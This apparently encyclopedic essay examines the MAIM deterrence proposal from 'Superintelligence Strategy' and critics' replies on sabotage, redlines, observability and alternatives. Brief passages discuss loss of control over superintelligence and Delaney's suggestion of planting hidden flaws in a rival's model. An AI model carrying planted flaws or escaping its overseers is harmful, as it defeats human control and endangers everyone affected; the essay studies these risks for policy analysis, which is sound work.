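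Inspections could also make the race more dangerous near its end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while neither is close to AGI, but a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Under MAIM, it could sabotage the rival's project instead, which would be safer than rushing if it worked quietly but much more dangerous if it led to war. To discourage a last-minute rush, Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits.

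### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues also want the benefits of superintelligence shared. They see states' threats against each other's data centres as temporary, and envisage several states eventually supervising a slow intelligence recursion. This would give people time to check each generation of AI before it designed the next. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to last "for some years", until states can move to deterrence based on reliable verification.

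If the states split the benefits equally, neither state in Tan's model gains anything by deploying first. In the example where the damage from a disaster is set at 100, the loser would have to receive about 49.5 per cent of the benefits for the states to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two of them together. A vague promise to spread the benefits would be far from enough.

This ending closely resembles the international version of the monopoly strategy, the "CERN for AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside. In both, several governments oversee the creation of superintelligence and share the results. The governments would also have to prevent anyone else from secretly running a recursion, and if they succeeded, they would jointly hold a monopoly.

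The two plans differ mainly in their route. A consortium would ask rivals to pool their most valuable research before they had much reason to trust each other. Under MAIM, each state would keep its own AI industry and its ability to sabotage the others, so a partner that tried to take the results and continue alone could expect an attack. No state would have to disarm first, which was the sticking point of the Baruch Plan. But the supervised recursion is supposed to produce a superintelligence, and a partner that seized it might be able to defeat any sabotage. If it could, the threat of sabotage would no longer hold that partner to the agreement.

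## Would the threat of sabotage work? Critics and replies

Several critics of MAIM also oppose a race to monopolize superintelligence. They doubt that the threat of sabotage would prevent such a race, and some fear the threat would start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them in September 2025, six months after "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared.

### What a state loses by trying

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state that halts its AI development bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the programme either way. It may as well continue its programme and hope that the sabotage fails.

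Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and that a bid for it costs 5. If giving up the bid would leave the state with no advanced AI at all, the threat deters it only if sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of working. But Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat mainly at an intelligence recursion, so a state that complied could go on developing AI more slowly. If this slower AI is worth 30, the threshold depends on what the sabotage destroys:

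| Situation (illustrative) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter a bid |
|---|---|
| Giving up the bid means having no advanced AI | 95% |
| Slower AI is allowed, and survives the sabotage of a bid | 93% |
| Slower AI is allowed, but the sabotage of a bid destroys it too | 65% |

So the reply works well only if a state whose bid fails loses more than the bid itself. Bombing the data centres that run its ordinary AI would cause that larger loss, while corrupting a single training run would not. Precise sabotage is therefore a weaker deterrent, though it is less likely to start a war.

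David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, makes a related argument in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeds. He doubts that sabotage can achieve denial. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restart from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both continue at a slower pace. He grants that a few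 games are weak evidence, but if sabotage only delays a project, the threat may have to include attacks on other targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. A state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions, and others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not name these steps, but the top of the escalation ladder is wider hostilities. They therefore seem to move from denial to punishment, as Abecassis expected.

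Delay could still prevent a monopoly if it gave rivals time to catch up. Sabotage might also make a model less useful without destroying anything. Oscar Delaney, in an essay republished by IAPS, suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim that it had, so that the US military would not trust the model with sensitive work.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A state must also know when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but that a state may learn little from them about how close a rival is to superintelligence. New algorithms matter too, and spies can miss them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than leading American ones, and senior US officials said they were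 surprised. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to follow, or come from many laboratories at once. Spying has its own risks, because an agent who monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

Arnold describes two errors American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or they might overlook a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. Because the second mistake could be fatal, a frightened government might prefer to risk the first.

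Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to advanced AI development in general, not to MAIM. This only partly answers the criticism. Governments would misread each other in any race, but a policy of sabotage makes them more likely to attack because of a misreading.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large AI projects are running an intelligence recursion. Spies correctly identify 9 of them, but also raise the alarm over 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 projects. Only about 15 per cent of the alarms are then real. An alarm that unreliable would justify closer spying or a demand for an explanation, but would hardly justify a missile strike. The escalation ladder allows states to start with these milder steps if there is time to escalate slowly.

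Inspections would reduce false alarms, but Abecassis finds it circular to rely on the threat of sabotage to obtain them. The threat requires a redline, or trigger for attack, that outsiders can monitor, and they cannot monitor it without inspections. Ordinary espionage could replace inspections if it is good enough, but it may work better for one side than the other. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although leading Chinese companies reveal something about their work by releasing open models.

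### Where to draw the redline

Hendrycks and Khoja set their redline at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which a state could react, and that rivals may not recognize a very fast recursion in time. He gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks. They reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

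If those projections are right, a state with a cyberattack ready would have time to use it, but much less time to debate the evidence and negotiate first. At the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues assume, three months of recursion would produce two and a half years of ordinary progress.

Gradual change is probably a harder problem than speed. Abecassis also expects AI to take over research gradually, so a state could approach the redline in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended, and they can improve it further after training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in coding agents' work for AI engineers. A laboratory could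 also keep a few people to approve the AIs' decisions and claim that its research was not fully autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a redline does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Laws can also be effective when they use vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are more careful because they could be shot down, even though they do not know exactly what would provoke it.

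These examples show that vague threats can deter. But if Russia misjudged NATO's patience, NATO could still respond afterwards. A state that waited too long during a recursion might face a superintelligence able to defeat its attack. Vagueness is therefore more dangerous under MAIM, and it probably pushes a cautious government to act early.

Abecassis would draw the redline much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could see both more easily, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later. This would be close to a moratorium backed by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for such a moratorium in 2023 and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could eventually support earlier redlines, so their disagreement with Abecassis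 is mostly about timing.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious redline, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will very likely survive and very likely reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are hard to lose control of, and both sides understand the situation.

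In their comparison, MAIM lacks a clear redline, good visibility, reliable attribution and a shared understanding. They are unsure about the other three conditions. A maiming attack might fail, for example, because a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training runs elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. "Superintelligence Strategy" contributes to the confusion by using the phrase "retaliatory response" in its conclusion.

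Hendrycks and Khoja are mostly right about attribution. A government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to begin, whether or not it would learn who sabotaged it. Also, Wildeford and Delaney's point about attribution concerns attacks by AIs, not attacks on AI projects. But Hendrycks and Khoja want the early steps of the escalation ladder to serve as messages as well, and a government that does not know who sabotaged its project does not know whom to negotiate with.

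The objection about reliability still stands after the reply, and may even be stronger. A few surviving missiles are enough to deter a nuclear attack, but a maiming attack must stop the project or at least delay it long enough. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit so many if only a few sites could run a recursion. A reply to Wildeford and Delaney on their own site concedes that MAIM is less stable than MAD, but says there is little difficulty as long as there are few leading data centres and their security is terrible. That defence will weaken as security improves and computing power spreads.

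### Does the threat invite war?

Mazarr points out that MAD discouraged first strikes, while MAIM depends on being ready to make them. He repeats a warning from the RAND commentary that rivals would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a possible failure in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first.

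Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM offers less drastic steps and a way to discuss them. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND commentary's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They consider sabotage self-defence and apply that description to the bid for total dominance instead.

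This reply is convincing against the monopoly strategy, because an open race would produce the same suspicions without any agreed steps short of war. It is less convincing against proposals for mutual restraint, which would try to prevent both the race and the sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) compare MAIM with a race and cannot determine which carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

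Whether the threat of sabotage would work depends largely on how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat as proof that an ambiguous redline can work. But if such threats work, they may also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project.

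The United States could strengthen this effect by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney say this policy would be risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed redlines, and that it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. In practice, it would be the monopoly strategy with better protection. China would then have to attack early, escalate further or give in, and nobody can be confident that it would give in.

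### Delaney's three claims

Delaney later broke the argument into three claims and put a rough probability on each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

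The second and third claims are tied as the weakest. Delaney doubts the second because China would fear escalation and have to break with present norms. He doubts the third because the attacks might fail, or because American leaders might think backing down would look weak.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Delaney does not settle the separate question of whether people should try to bring about a slow, joint development of superintelligence under the continued threat of sabotage. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

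The 25 per cent figure should not be read as the chance that deterrence works, because it leaves out cases where the threat alone keeps the United States from racing. Delaney's second claim is false in those cases, since it requires attacks that cause a delay. His numbers are more useful for judging the monopoly strategy, which faces a serious problem if the first two claims hold. The numbers imply a 42 per cent chance of damaging Chinese attacks, including a 17 per cent chance that the United States then refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but a supporter of the monopoly strategy would need much lower probabilities to consider it safe.

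### Other ways to avoid a monopoly race

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, keeps the paper's aims of staying competitive and learning as much as possible about rivals' AI, but drops the threat of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also protect its society against AI-enabled attacks. Each would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, whereas "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes an understanding not to fortify it.

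The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state could dominate the rest. If a recursion produced a sudden lead, states would find it hard to keep the promise not to attack. Parts of the plan also conflict, since a country cannot easily learn about its rival's AI if the rival is hiding it.

Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), makes resilience even more central. It recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Like "Superintelligence Strategy", it draws on the Cold War and aims to avoid an all-out race, but it drops both sabotage and any attempt to restrict the pace of AI. The strategy would let the United States prepare without China's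 cooperation. But military defences would do little about loss of control, and the strategy would not slow a project heading for it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a position closer to the paper's. They keep deterrence as a possible temporary measure but rely more on international agreements, backed by inspections and penalties such as economic sanctions. They expect better algorithms and distributed computing to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave saboteurs without an obvious target. AI could also become so good at repairing software that cyberattacks stopped working. If missiles were then the only way to sabotage a data centre, a mistaken belief about what was happening inside one could start a nuclear war.

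In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model, each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these numbers it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, so even a small penalty for racing alone would make holding back the better choice. Deterrence could supply that penalty through either sabotage or sanctions, and two states that trusted each other to hold back would then have reason to do so.

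Rendall, Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and their colleagues want the United States and China to work together on AI safety instead of relying on sabotage, and to share what each discovers alone. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They agree with "Superintelligence Strategy" that leaders in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and add that racing also risks losing the race and provoking a war. But they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

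Sharing knowledge of how to control AI is in each state's interest, because a rival's loss of control would endanger everyone. States might manage to share it even if they could not agree on limits to AI. But a reliable method of control would give states more reason to fear domination by a rival, because it would make a monopoly more useful to whichever state achieved one first.
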